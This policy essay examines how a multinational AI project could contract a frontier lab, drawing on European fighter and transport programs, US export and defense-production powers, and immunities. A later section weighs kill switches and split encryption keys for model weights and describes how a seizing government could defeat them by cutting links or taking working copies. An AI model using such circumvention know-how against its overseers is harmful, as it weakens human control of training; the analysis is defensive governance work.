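The four governments make the decisions but don't sign contracts with the manufacturers directly. NETMA, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency, coordinates the project and manages the contracts for them. Its main counterpart is Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, a company near Munich that divides the work among the manufacturers that own it. Today these are BAE Systems in Britain, Leonardo in Italy, and Airbus for both Germany and Spain. Another joint company, Eurojet, does the same for the engine makers.

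The original Eurofighter plan gave British and German firms 33% of the work each, Italian firms 21% and Spanish firms 13%, roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft each government meant to buy. Then the Cold War ended and the governments cut their orders.

| Aircraft (share of total) | Britain | Germany | Italy | Spain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 250 (33%) | 250 (33%) | 165 (22%) | 100 (13%) | 765 |
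| After the cuts, 1995 | 232 (40%) | 140 (24%) | 121 (21%) | 87 (15%) | 580 |
| Production agreement | 232 (37%) | 180 (29%) | 121 (20%) | 87 (14%) | 620 |
| Under contract by 2011 | 160 (34%) | 143 (30%) | 96 (20%) | 73 (15%) | 472 |

Germany cut its order by far the most. If work had been divided in proportion to orders, German firms' share would have dropped from a third to about a quarter, which Germany refused to accept. In January 1996 it agreed to buy another 40 aircraft, at least partly for the sake of jobs, and its firms kept nearly 30% of the work.

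Later cuts saved less than the governments hoped, because each had commitments to its partners and their industry. In 2009 Britain signed for 16 more aircraft, plus 24 to replace those it had diverted to Saudi Arabia. The Ministry of Defence committed an extra £2.7 billion to Typhoon that year, when its plans already exceeded its budget, according to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2010* (2010).

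### What the arrangement cost Britain

Britain expected its first Typhoon in December 1998 and received it in June 2003, 54 months late. The National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) attributes 22 of those months to the collaborative arrangements and the rest to difficult technology, which rigid work shares made harder to manage. The Independent reported an earlier audit's estimate that keeping old Jaguars and Tornados flying because of the delay would cost the air force £104 million.

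Developing Eurofighter cost Britain £6.7 billion, more than twice what it had approved in 1987. Production stayed within the £13.5 billion approved in 1996, but Britain got 160 aircraft instead of 232. Development and production together cost about £126 million per aircraft, 75% more than the planned £72 million.

The auditors attributed £2.2 billion of the £3.5 billion overrun to inefficient collaboration, obligations to partners and complex technology. They could not separate these causes, so the cost of the work shares alone is unknown. Their consultants found that production costs were similar to those of comparable aircraft, which suggests that the first estimates were too low. Britain would have paid the whole development bill if it had built the fighter alone.

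The evidence on slow decisions is stronger. Governments are supposed to answer a proposal within 40 working days, but key decisions need all four to agree. A British-only upgrade that let early Typhoons attack ground targets took four years, from June 2004 to July 2008. The four-nation upgrade for later aircraft began in April 2005, and the auditors expected it in June 2012. It was a larger job, but the partners also had to agree on the use of test aircraft, and industry needed a year to produce an acceptable proposal. British Typhoons flew 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while each of the other three fleets flew fewer than 4,000, so those countries had less reason to hurry.

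In 2008 Britain ordered spares through the collaborative arrangements for Typhoons it was sending to the Falkland Islands. By August 2010, 70% had arrived on time, 18% had arrived late and 12% were still missing. The contract had no penalty for late delivery, and the air force had to take parts from other Typhoons. By contrast, BAE Systems largely met the targets in a separate, British-only contract to keep a set number of aircraft available. The two jobs differ, since spares come from suppliers in four countries, but only the British contract gave one client a clear result to enforce.

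### OCCAR and balance across programs

In 1998 Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed to stop demanding that each country's firms get a share of the work on every joint program exactly equal to their government's share of the cost. That principle is called *juste retour*, or fair return. They signed a convention at Farnborough on 9 September to set up OCCAR, a joint agency that manages weapons programs from Bonn. The convention took effect on 28 January 2001, according to OCCAR.

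In Article 5 of the OCCAR Convention, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1999), the members give up calculating industrial return program by program and aim for an "overall multi-programme/multi-year balance". For example, a country that pays 30% of two equally expensive programs could get 20% of the work on one and 40% on the other. According to OCCAR's *Policies & Methods*, the members changed the rule because rigid shares had reduced the benefits of competition and cooperation. The agency keeps a running record of what each country has paid and how much work its firms have received.

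The economist Giorgi describes the aim as long-term equity between the participants. A government that accepts less than its share of the work today has to believe that there will be other programs, and that its partners will make up the shortfall in them.

OCCAR also appoints its staff on merit instead of by nationality. RUSI's *House of Commons Report reignites concerns over Typhoon Project* says OCCAR has a better reputation for professional procurement than NETMA, which it describes as slow and bureaucratic. But OCCAR's members could still veto decisions. As first agreed, the convention required unanimity on the most important matters. On others, ten votes could block a decision, and each founder had ten.

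### The A400M

The A400M military transport was the main test of OCCAR's approach. In May 2003 the agency signed a contract with Airbus Military for seven countries: Germany, France, Spain, Britain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg. They ordered 180 aircraft at a fixed price of about €20 billion, with the first due in 2009. Airbus was to run the program like one of its airliner programs and choose suppliers on commercial grounds.

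Even before the signing, national interests again influenced the choice of engine. Airbus had a reportedly much cheaper offer from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but under pressure from European governments it chose a new design from a European consortium. That engine's control software became one of the main causes of delay.

By 2009 the program was years late, and estimates of the overrun reached €11 billion. The delay had given the customers a right to cancel, but they needed the aircraft and had jobs at stake. EADS, then the parent company of Airbus, also threatened to stop the program. In March 2010 the governments agreed in principle to pay €2 billion more, waive damages for the delay and make some payments earlier. They also offered €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export income. EADS absorbed billions in losses. By the time the two sides signed the amended contract in April 2011,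 the order had fallen to 170 aircraft. France received the first one in 2013.

OCCAR's rule does not fully explain this. A fixed price for an aircraft that nobody had yet designed would have been risky however the work was divided. But the governments had given up detailed control in exchange for a firm price, and then could not hold the company to it. A joint AI project that bought a frontier model at a fixed price could end up in the same position halfway through training.

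### Two new fighter programs

Britain, Japan and Italy are developing a fighter under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Their 2023 treaty created GIGO, an international body with its own legal identity, to act as the client. On the industrial side, BAE Systems, Leonardo and the Japanese company JAIEC each own a third of a joint company called Edgewing.

*Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that the three governments gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion on 3 July 2026. Britain had delayed its defense spending plan for months, so the partners had kept work going with a £686 million contract that ran out on 30 June. Britain published the plan the same day and promised £8.6 billion over four years. Japan's prime minister had reportedly threatened to cancel a visit over the missing money. The contractor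 was exposed to one member's budget delay despite the treaty and joint agency.

Other countries now want to join GCAP. Canada became the first observer in July (Dominguez, 2026, *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*), and Britain offered Germany a route into the project in October. Germany agreed to explore the offer but has not made a decision (Großwald, 2026, *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan*). Italy supports full German membership, with observer status as a step toward it (D'Urso, 2026, *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*).

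Germany is looking for a new program because its fighter project with France and Spain has collapsed. The fighter was the core of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a €100 billion plan that also included drones and a secure data network. France's procurement agency signed the 2022 development contract on behalf of all three states. Dassault Aviation, which builds France's Rafale, was to lead on the fighter, with Airbus as its main partner. But Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it would have twice as much say as Dassault if the three countries had equal weight. Dassault complained that it could not lead without choosing its own suppliers, while Airbus insisted on keeping to the agreed partnership.

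In June 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz concluded that they could not break the deadlock (Rinke 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Both the companies and the governments had contributed to it. France wanted a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said Germany needed neither. If the governments had wanted the same aircraft, they could have put more pressure on the companies to settle.

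Both companies had alternatives. Dassault depends almost entirely on the French state but accepts little interference from it, and it will build France's next fighter alone, according to ntv's *An Dassault beißt sich nicht nur Merz die Zähne aus* (2026). Euronews reported in *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) that Airbus was leading a new German-backed consortium within days of the collapse. By late October Airbus was also exploring a role in GCAP but did not want to be a junior partner, according to *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026).

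Employee representatives at Airbus's Manching site reject GCAP and want a national fighter that foreign partners could join later. Satam (2026) reports in *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* that the Bundestag member who follows the air force prefers a project with Spain and Sweden. Officials had also warned in internal government documents that Germany might get a subordinate industrial role.

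### Who speaks for the client

| Program | Who signs for the states | Who signs for industry | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | NETMA | Eurofighter GmbH | By number of aircraft ordered |
| A400M | OCCAR | Airbus | Airbus chooses suppliers, under political pressure; OCCAR aims for balance across programs |
| GCAP | GIGO | Edgewing | Three equal owners |
| FCAS fighter (ended) | French procurement agency | Dassault and Airbus | In dispute until the end |

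In all four programs, one body could sign for the states but could not settle their disagreements. NETMA could pass on an instruction only after four governments had agreed. Until then, the manufacturers carried on with the last agreed version, which suited any firm that disliked the change.

A contractor also has more ways to resist instructions when several governments must agree on them, because it can lobby its own government to block them. German industry kept its share of Eurofighter this way, and Dassault could count on the French government to buy its next fighter whatever happened to FCAS. The tactic does not always work. The A400M customers negotiated with EADS as a group and made it accept large losses.

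AI labs would have fewer governments to turn to for backing than aerospace firms do. The leading candidates for a joint project are American companies, except Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain but has an American parent. Countries such as South Korea or the Netherlands would have no national lab to defend, so fights over the main contract would be rarer than in aerospace. The danger is that a lab would have the backing of one very powerful government, especially if the United States held most of the votes, as it would under Forethought's plan.

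### Replacing a firm that holds a national share

Work shares also make it harder to dismiss a contractor. If Britain's share of Typhoon has to go to British industry, only BAE Systems can take on most of the airframe work. If BAE performed badly and the partners wanted to move the work to Germany, Britain would lose jobs that its orders were supposed to pay for, and it could veto the change. The client therefore has to offer the contractor's own government something in return for its consent, in addition to bearing the usual cost and delay of switching.

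Eurodrone is a partial exception. OCCAR manages the program for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, with Airbus as prime contractor and Dassault as a major subcontractor. In July 2026 Dassault's chief executive accused Airbus of trying to exclude his company, Singsit (2026) reports in *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project*. By November Dassault was out of the program and had started arbitration, seeking compensation from Airbus. According to La Lettre's *Eurodrone : Airbus et Dassault vont régler leurs comptes devant un tribunal arbitral* (2026), the split should reduce the cost to the armed forces, which are staying in the program. A program can therefore drop a national champion, but compensation may be owed, and the arbitrators have yet to decide how much.

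### What a joint AI project could copy

A joint project could give one body the legal power to sign the contract, as GCAP does, and staff it on merit, as OCCAR does. The project should also collect the money for a whole training run before the run begins. If funding is late, a stop-gap contract can keep aircraft designers at work for a few months, but a lab might lose the large cluster it has reserved to another customer. Observer status would let countries see how the project works before they pay for a vote.

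The joint project could not copy the consensus rule for daily decisions. If each government has an 80% chance of answering within 40 working days, the chance that all of them answer in time is 41% with four governments (0.8^4) and 13% with nine. Even a round in which every government answers on time would take about two months, which would cost $800 million at the $400 million a month used earlier to illustrate the cost of delay.

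The contract also has to specify what the lab does while its clients disagree. A manufacturer can usually keep building the last agreed version of an aircraft without harm, but continuing to train a model that some members think is dangerous may be harmful. As with step-in, the project's director could have an emergency power to order a short pause without a vote.

Work shares would fit AI training badly. Each of the four Eurofighter countries has its own final assembly line, which is wasteful, but every line produces complete aircraft. A training run produces one model, and its engineers have to adjust the data, code and computers together. The project could spread a run over data centers in several countries if the connections were fast enough, but giving each national firm control over part of the training would lead to the same kind of dispute as the one between Airbus and Dassault.

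The work around the training run is easier to divide. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany already earn money from the chip supply chain, so buying computers would return part of their contributions without a quota. Other members could host data centers or supply power. Britain could do much of the safety testing through its AI Security Institute. The project can choose the best of several bidders for these jobs, so it could still replace a firm that did them badly.

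A joint project would struggle to balance work across programs as OCCAR does. It might train one major model every year or two, so it would have few chances to make up for giving a country little work on the last one. If members expected the next model to be the last that mattered, a promise of later work would have no value to them.

Weights also make it harder to tie what a government receives to what it pays. When Germany cut its order from 250 aircraft to 180, it got 70 fewer aircraft. A government that cuts its contribution to a model but holds a copy of the weights can still use the whole model. The project would have to tie access, votes or profits to payment, as Forethought does with equity, and keep the weights on computers that no single member could run alone. For most members, those rights would have to replace the factory jobs that persuaded European governments to keep paying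 for Eurofighter.

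## The home state's power over a contracted firm

A joint project could lose control of a lab even if its contract gives every member rights, because the lab has to obey its home state, the country where it is incorporated or based. If that government orders the lab to stop sharing its work with the other members, managers who refuse could go to prison, while complying usually exposes the company only to a claim for breach of contract. The home state of OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. Google DeepMind in effect has two, Britain and the United States.

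### What Washington can order

| Power | Main legal basis | What a lab might have to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Accept government work and do it before other work | The president must consider it necessary or appropriate for national defense |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Keep weights and technical information from foreigners, including its own staff | Lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model counts as an export |
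| Secrecy | Classification rules; Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Keep results from partners and uncleared staff | The government must own, control or have commissioned the information, or the inventor must have applied for a patent |
| Data demands | CLOUD Act of 2018; Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Hand over records, including some stored abroad | Officials need a warrant, a subpoena or another form of legal authority |
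| Sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Stop dealing with named foreigners | The president must declare an emergency, and "informational materials" are exempt |

Only the Defense Production Act can make a lab take on new work. The act also lets the president control a material's general distribution in the market, but only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, a finding listed in Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Washington might use this power to take over so much computing that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model.

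Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform. A lab that had trained models only for itself might rely on that exception, but a lab that already trained models for a joint project would find that much harder. The Defense Production Act also protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract, so the project could not expect a US court to make the lab pay.

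Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its August text for a stopgap funding law, alongside other extensions that end on 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law also runs to 11 December, so Congress probably has to renew the powers again that month. A House bill would extend them for five years but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

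Classification could divide the lab's team, because foreign citizens normally can't hold US security clearances. Since the 1988 Supreme Court case *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges have rarely questioned a decision to refuse or revoke a clearance. Storing records in another founding country would not necessarily protect them from US demands, because the CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. A lab that ran the model for the project's members might count as such a company.

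Sanctions can reach an international body through its suppliers. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Sanctions on the whole of Forethought's project are unlikely because the US would lead it, whereas the US has never joined the court. But Washington could sanction one member's officials during a dispute.

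### Models withdrawn by letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to keep every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was on sale to the public, while Mythos, which had weaker safeguards, was for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

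Two weeks later the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

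The order also affected allied governments. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. Other members of a joint project could lose access just as quickly if they depended on a model running in the US.

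The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users who see only a model's answers have not received its technology. A customer has also sued, claiming that the department exceeded its powers.

Those doubts would be little help to a joint project. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that model weights are the clearest case for export controls because they are the technology itself. A project with data centers in several countries would have to send the weights abroad. Its foreign researchers would also work on them directly, and US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

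The US government also claims authority over American chips after they leave the country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips for data centers that provide significant computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal is on that list, but a country that joined later might be.

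### China's equivalents

China has similar powers and fewer independent courts to limit them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. Export rules let Beijing stop companies from transferring restricted technology, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources.

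The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to formally seize companies because it can steer them through party channels, model registration and the allocation of computers. If Beijing uses these powers too heavily, a lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

### What an international organization can protect

A joint project with its own legal identity could ask its members for immunities. The usual model is the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, which makes UN premises inviolable and protects the organization's property and archives from search or seizure, wherever they are and whoever holds them. A host-country agreement sets out how such protections work at a particular site. They can cover servers, since Estonia obtained similar protection for a government data center in Luxembourg in 2017.

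These rules could protect a joint project's own computers, and its copy of the weights if the treaty defined weights as archives. But the project could not rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 for this protection, because the Act lets the president limit or revoke an organization's immunities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court also ruled that the Act gives these organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally does not cover lawsuits over commercial activity, such as selling access to a model. The project would need a treaty and a US law implementing it, and Congress could still override both with a later law.

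An international organization's immunities usually do not extend to its contractors' staff and property. Governments grant immunities so that the organization can work without interference, and they don't want a private company with other customers to escape tax, labor or criminal law by signing a contract. When governments do protect contractors, it is usually from the host country's courts, not those of the contractor's home country. Foreign contractors in Iraq had immunity from Iraqi courts under a 2004 order, but an American court still convicted four guards from the US firm Blackwater over the 2007 killing of civilians in Baghdad.

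A lab's code, leased servers and researchers would remain under US law. The project could hire some researchers directly, but governments often give their own citizens only limited immunity.

The project could also ask the home state to promise not to use its powers against the work. A partial precedent is the US decision in 2024 to exempt much of its defense trade with approved companies in Australia and Britain from individual licenses. A similar exemption could cover a joint project's weights, code and foreign staff. It would be most useful in ordinary times, because a government that wanted the model for itself could withdraw the exemption by citing national security.

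### Germany and the Saudi Typhoons

Germany's block on Typhoon sales to Saudi Arabia shows that one partner's law can stop the other partners' exports even without a takeover. German firms build major parts of every Typhoon, including the center fuselage, and need a government license to export them. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a preliminary agreement with Britain for 48 aircraft. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, and Germany stopped approving arms exports to Saudi Arabia.

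Germany later relaxed the rules for some parts in joint European programs, but not for new Saudi Typhoons. Britain's foreign secretary wrote to his German counterpart to object, but Britain had no way to force Germany to lift the block. In January 2024 Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, dropped Germany's objection to the sale, citing Saudi Arabia's role in shooting down missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at Israel. By late 2025 Saudi Arabia had still not signed a firm order for the Typhoons, and President Trump had said the US would sell it F-35s. The delay may have cost the partners the sale, though Saudi Arabia had other reasons to want the American jet.

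In 2019, France and Germany tried to limit export vetoes by agreeing that neither would normally block the other's exports if its own parts made up less than 20% of their value. On joint government programs, either could object only if an export threatened its direct interests or national security. A percentage threshold would be hard to apply to an AI model, because a country might pay little of the cost but have the only people who could train it.

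### Forethought's technical checks

Germany could only stop a transfer, but the US could both stop a lab from sharing its work and order it to continue alone. Forethought proposes three technical checks against this. The project would put half its computers outside the US and give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. If feasible, it would also encrypt and divide the weights so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine.

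The draft treaty includes only the first check. Read literally, it would even let the project put all its computers in the US, because the second half of them must be in "a Founding Member country or countries", and the US is a founding member.

The project would encrypt the weights with a key and split the key by a well-established method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five, and each founder gets a different point on the polynomial's curve. Any six points determine the curve and so the key, while five reveal nothing about the key. Any six of the other eight founders could therefore unlock the weights without the US.

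However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and training changes them at every step. Some chips can hide the working copy from whoever operates the machine, but in 2025 researchers with physical access defeated leading versions of this protection using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Splitting the key would therefore protect a stored model much better than one in use.

A kill switch could stop machines on command, or it could let them run only while they kept receiving permission. A government that seized a data center could defeat the first design by cutting the network connection, but under the second design that would stop the machines until engineers bypassed the switch.

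### An order to train for one government

Suppose an American lab is training a model for the project on machines split equally between the US and other founding countries. With three months of the run left, the president decides that only the US should have the model.

1. The Commerce Department orders the lab not to share weights or code with foreigners, and the Defense Department places a priority order for the rest of the run. A person who willfully breaks export controls faces up to 20 years in prison, and one who willfully defies a priority order faces up to a year. The other members can call this a breach of the treaty, but a ruling could take longer than the training run. No technical check prevents this step.

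2. The lab removes its foreign staff from the work. The government can then exempt the people it needs, as it did for Anthropic's employees after two weeks. The technical checks don't matter here, but the researchers do, because an order to the company does not stop its employees from resigning.

3. Officials take over the American data centers and cut their links abroad. A switch that waits for a stop command fails if they cut the connection first. A switch that needs fresh permission every hour holds, and the machines stop within an hour. The computers abroad are also out of reach. If the switches fail, the remaining half of the machines would need about six months to finish the run instead of three.

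4. The lab looks for a usable copy of the weights. Stored copies stay locked, because the US has only one of the six shares it needs. But the simplest way to spread training over distant sites is to give each site a full copy of the model. The American machines would then have a working copy in memory, and the split key would fail unless the chips hid that copy or the kill switch erased it.

5. If it gets a copy, the lab continues on its commercial computers. These have no project kill switches, and a company with leases as large as Anthropic's might have enough machines. All three checks have now failed. Without a copy, the lab would have to start from an older model, which could cost months. That delay would be shorter if the lab had a commercial model nearly as good as the project's.

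6. The other founders unlock their last saved version and run it on their own computers. The spread of computers and the split key both help them here. To continue training they would also need the standby team, which would have to be in another founding country because an American one could face the same orders.

The US could also disrupt the sixth step, since it would have access to the kill switches for machines abroad. Requiring two founders to act together would prevent the US from stopping those machines alone. It would also make wrongful stops less likely. If each founder had an independent 2% chance per year of wrongly stopping a run, nine founders with separate switches would have a 17% chance of at least one wrongful stop a year (1 − 0.98^9). The chance of two or more founders making that mistake in the same year is only about 1.3%.

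The checks would be stronger if the project kept the lab's people and its machines in different countries. An American lab could train the model entirely on computers in Canada or the Netherlands. Washington could order the staff to stop cooperating, and the host country could seize the machines, but neither government could easily continue the training alone.

The staff could still try to copy the weights home over the network, so the host would have to limit outgoing traffic. A 10-terabyte file would take 1,000 days to send over a link capped at 10 gigabytes a day. The US would give up the half of the computers that Forethought offers it as an incentive to join, so it might accept this arrangement only for the most dangerous training runs.

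## Whether frontier labs could work as contractors and keep their identity

Safeguards against a home state are useful only if a lab agrees to work for the joint project and is still worth hiring afterward. A company's identity consists of its shareholders and board, its staff, its products and its purpose. Anthropic's purpose is partly a legal matter. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

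The argument that a lab could do contract work and keep all this has five premises:

1. The companies would accept the terms.
2. The project could specify the work and judge it.
3. The key staff would stay.
4. Governments could match private money and computing.
5. The lab could keep its commercial business without undoing the project's control.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, a contract that barred a lab from selling anything else would protect the project's control, but few companies would sign it.

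### Would the companies sign?

DuPont took a fee of one dollar for Hanford, and the job hardly affected its ordinary business. Anthropic has much more to lose. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it had committed to nearly $900 billion of spending (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion.

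Anthropic's run rate, meaning current sales projected over a full year, had reached $81 billion by then, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). The $500 million fee in the earlier training example equals a little over two days of that. Revenue isn't profit, but no board could justify to shareholders turning customers away for such a fee.

The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that OpenAI has also filed to go public, probably in 2027, and that Google's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $100 billion. Google would therefore have money in two of the three companies that Forethought names as possible contractors.

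The labs need things only governments can give them. The Cairo Review lists support for chips, power, permits, government sales and access to foreign markets. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned of "political backlash" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). A company with those worries might value indemnity, or a promise that officials won't suddenly cut off its models, more than a larger fee.

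Washington could get much of what it wants without a contract. The Cairo Review forecasts that the labs will stay in private hands but come to resemble defense firms, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. Officials would begin with reports and tests, then attach conditions to training runs and releases, and finally bring the labs into classified development. They would avoid a takeover because it would raise difficult questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law.

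That forecast fits the events of 2026 well. But a government that only reports on, restricts and borrows private models does not commission any, and American rules give allied governments no rights over American labs. A group of states has more reason than the US alone to want a contract, so the US might be the hardest member to persuade.

### Could the project specify and judge the work?

Hallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to describe how little of it follows a set procedure. Researchers choose some settings on a hunch. Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, while others disappoint and take careful study to understand. A contract can hardly specify results that the lab itself can't predict. Hallard expects officials to rely on what they can see, such as benchmark scores, audit trails and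 a lab's eagerness to agree, and expects labs to start working toward those measures. Officials would also start with less technical knowledge than the labs. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies.

Adam Thierer objects to government direction altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it three days after President Trump said the US might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas a government that co-owned AI systems would have to pick the firms and the technical solutions. He rejects outright ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit sharing. He thinks broad taxes and general regulation would deal with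 the risks better.

Thierer doesn't discuss a contract for a single model. Most of his argument wouldn't apply to a project that hired one lab and left the others free to compete, because the project would be one more customer with unusual requirements. It would apply to Forethought's version, because a ban on other large training runs would close off rival approaches. The ban would also leave the project without commercial models to compare with its contractor's work.

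The Army hired DuPont to build a full-scale plutonium plant before anyone had built one, so an uncertain result doesn't rule out a contract. The project could make a few large decisions, such as the size of the training run and the conditions for release, and pay the lab's costs while the lab worked out the rest. Uncertainty is a stronger objection to contracting when decisions must be made in the middle of a run, because few officials could judge partial results.

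### Would the researchers stay?

Hallard thinks that the knowledge of a few researchers separates the leading labs from the rest, and that these researchers work best with particular colleagues. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it was still not back among the leading labs when Hallard wrote. A joint project could lose a team that it could not rebuild with money alone.

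The essay describes a scenario in which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic goes much further than it did. Officials first obtain an existing model on their own terms, but it falls behind the frontier within a quarter. They then get the newest model, but the lab's training makes it refuse some military requests. After a legal fight, they force the lab to retrain it. Employees stop working late and become more formal and guarded, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, whose job is to make models behave as intended.

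Investors then worry about political risk, and the lab struggles to raise money for its computing bills. The government guarantees those bills and asks for board seats in return. Clearance rules divide the staff, the shares lose value, and customers leave. The lab then also loses their usage data, which it needs to improve its next model. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

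So far, Anthropic's revenue and valuation have not followed this pattern. Its revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, before the dispute, and $65 billion at the end of July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. In May, while the dispute was still in court, investors valued the company at $965 billion.

These figures are weak evidence about the scenario, because the government never forced Anthropic to train a model against its will. A judge blocked the broadest measures about a month after the ban, and the later export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Anthropic's refusal may have helped it keep its staff. A lab can evidently survive a public fight with its government, but nobody knows whether it could survive being forced to train a model.

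Hallard's argument is about coercion, and only some of it applies to a contract that a lab signs willingly. Researchers have less to resent if they know the terms in advance and their employer may refuse an order that breaks an agreed safety rule. Those who object could stay in the lab's commercial work. But security clearances would divide even a willing workforce, and government reviews would slow it down. Shareholders would also put a lower value on a company whose best model belonged to someone else, even if its directors had agreed to the deal.

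A lab would consent once and then take instructions for years. The first time its researchers thought an instruction was wrong, they would be in much the same position as the staff in Hallard's scenario. Under Forethought's ban, a lab that refused to sign would also have to leave the frontier, so even its initial consent might not mean much.

Some of Hallard's evidence favors the project. OpenAI attracted top researchers as a nonprofit that offered little money, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety when leaving looked like a financial mistake. People with those motives might prefer a public project with real safety rules to a company that reports to shareholders every quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day it listed. Researchers who have already made their money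 can afford to quit, but also to accept lower pay on a public project.

Automation may weaken the researchers' bargaining position anyway. Hallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, which breaks under pressure, with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. Governments have decades of experience managing contractors like the second, and they might gain workable control by waiting. Resignations would then be less of a threat to the project, but the lab would lose one of its best protections against a bad client.

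### Could governments match private money and computing?

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Anthropic raised four-fifths of that in one share sale, and its multi-year spending commitments are nearly nine times as large. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) contrasts the Manhattan Project with AI, where the people, the intellectual property and the investment are all private. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post concludes that Washington owned the bomb project but is "a mere tenant" in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

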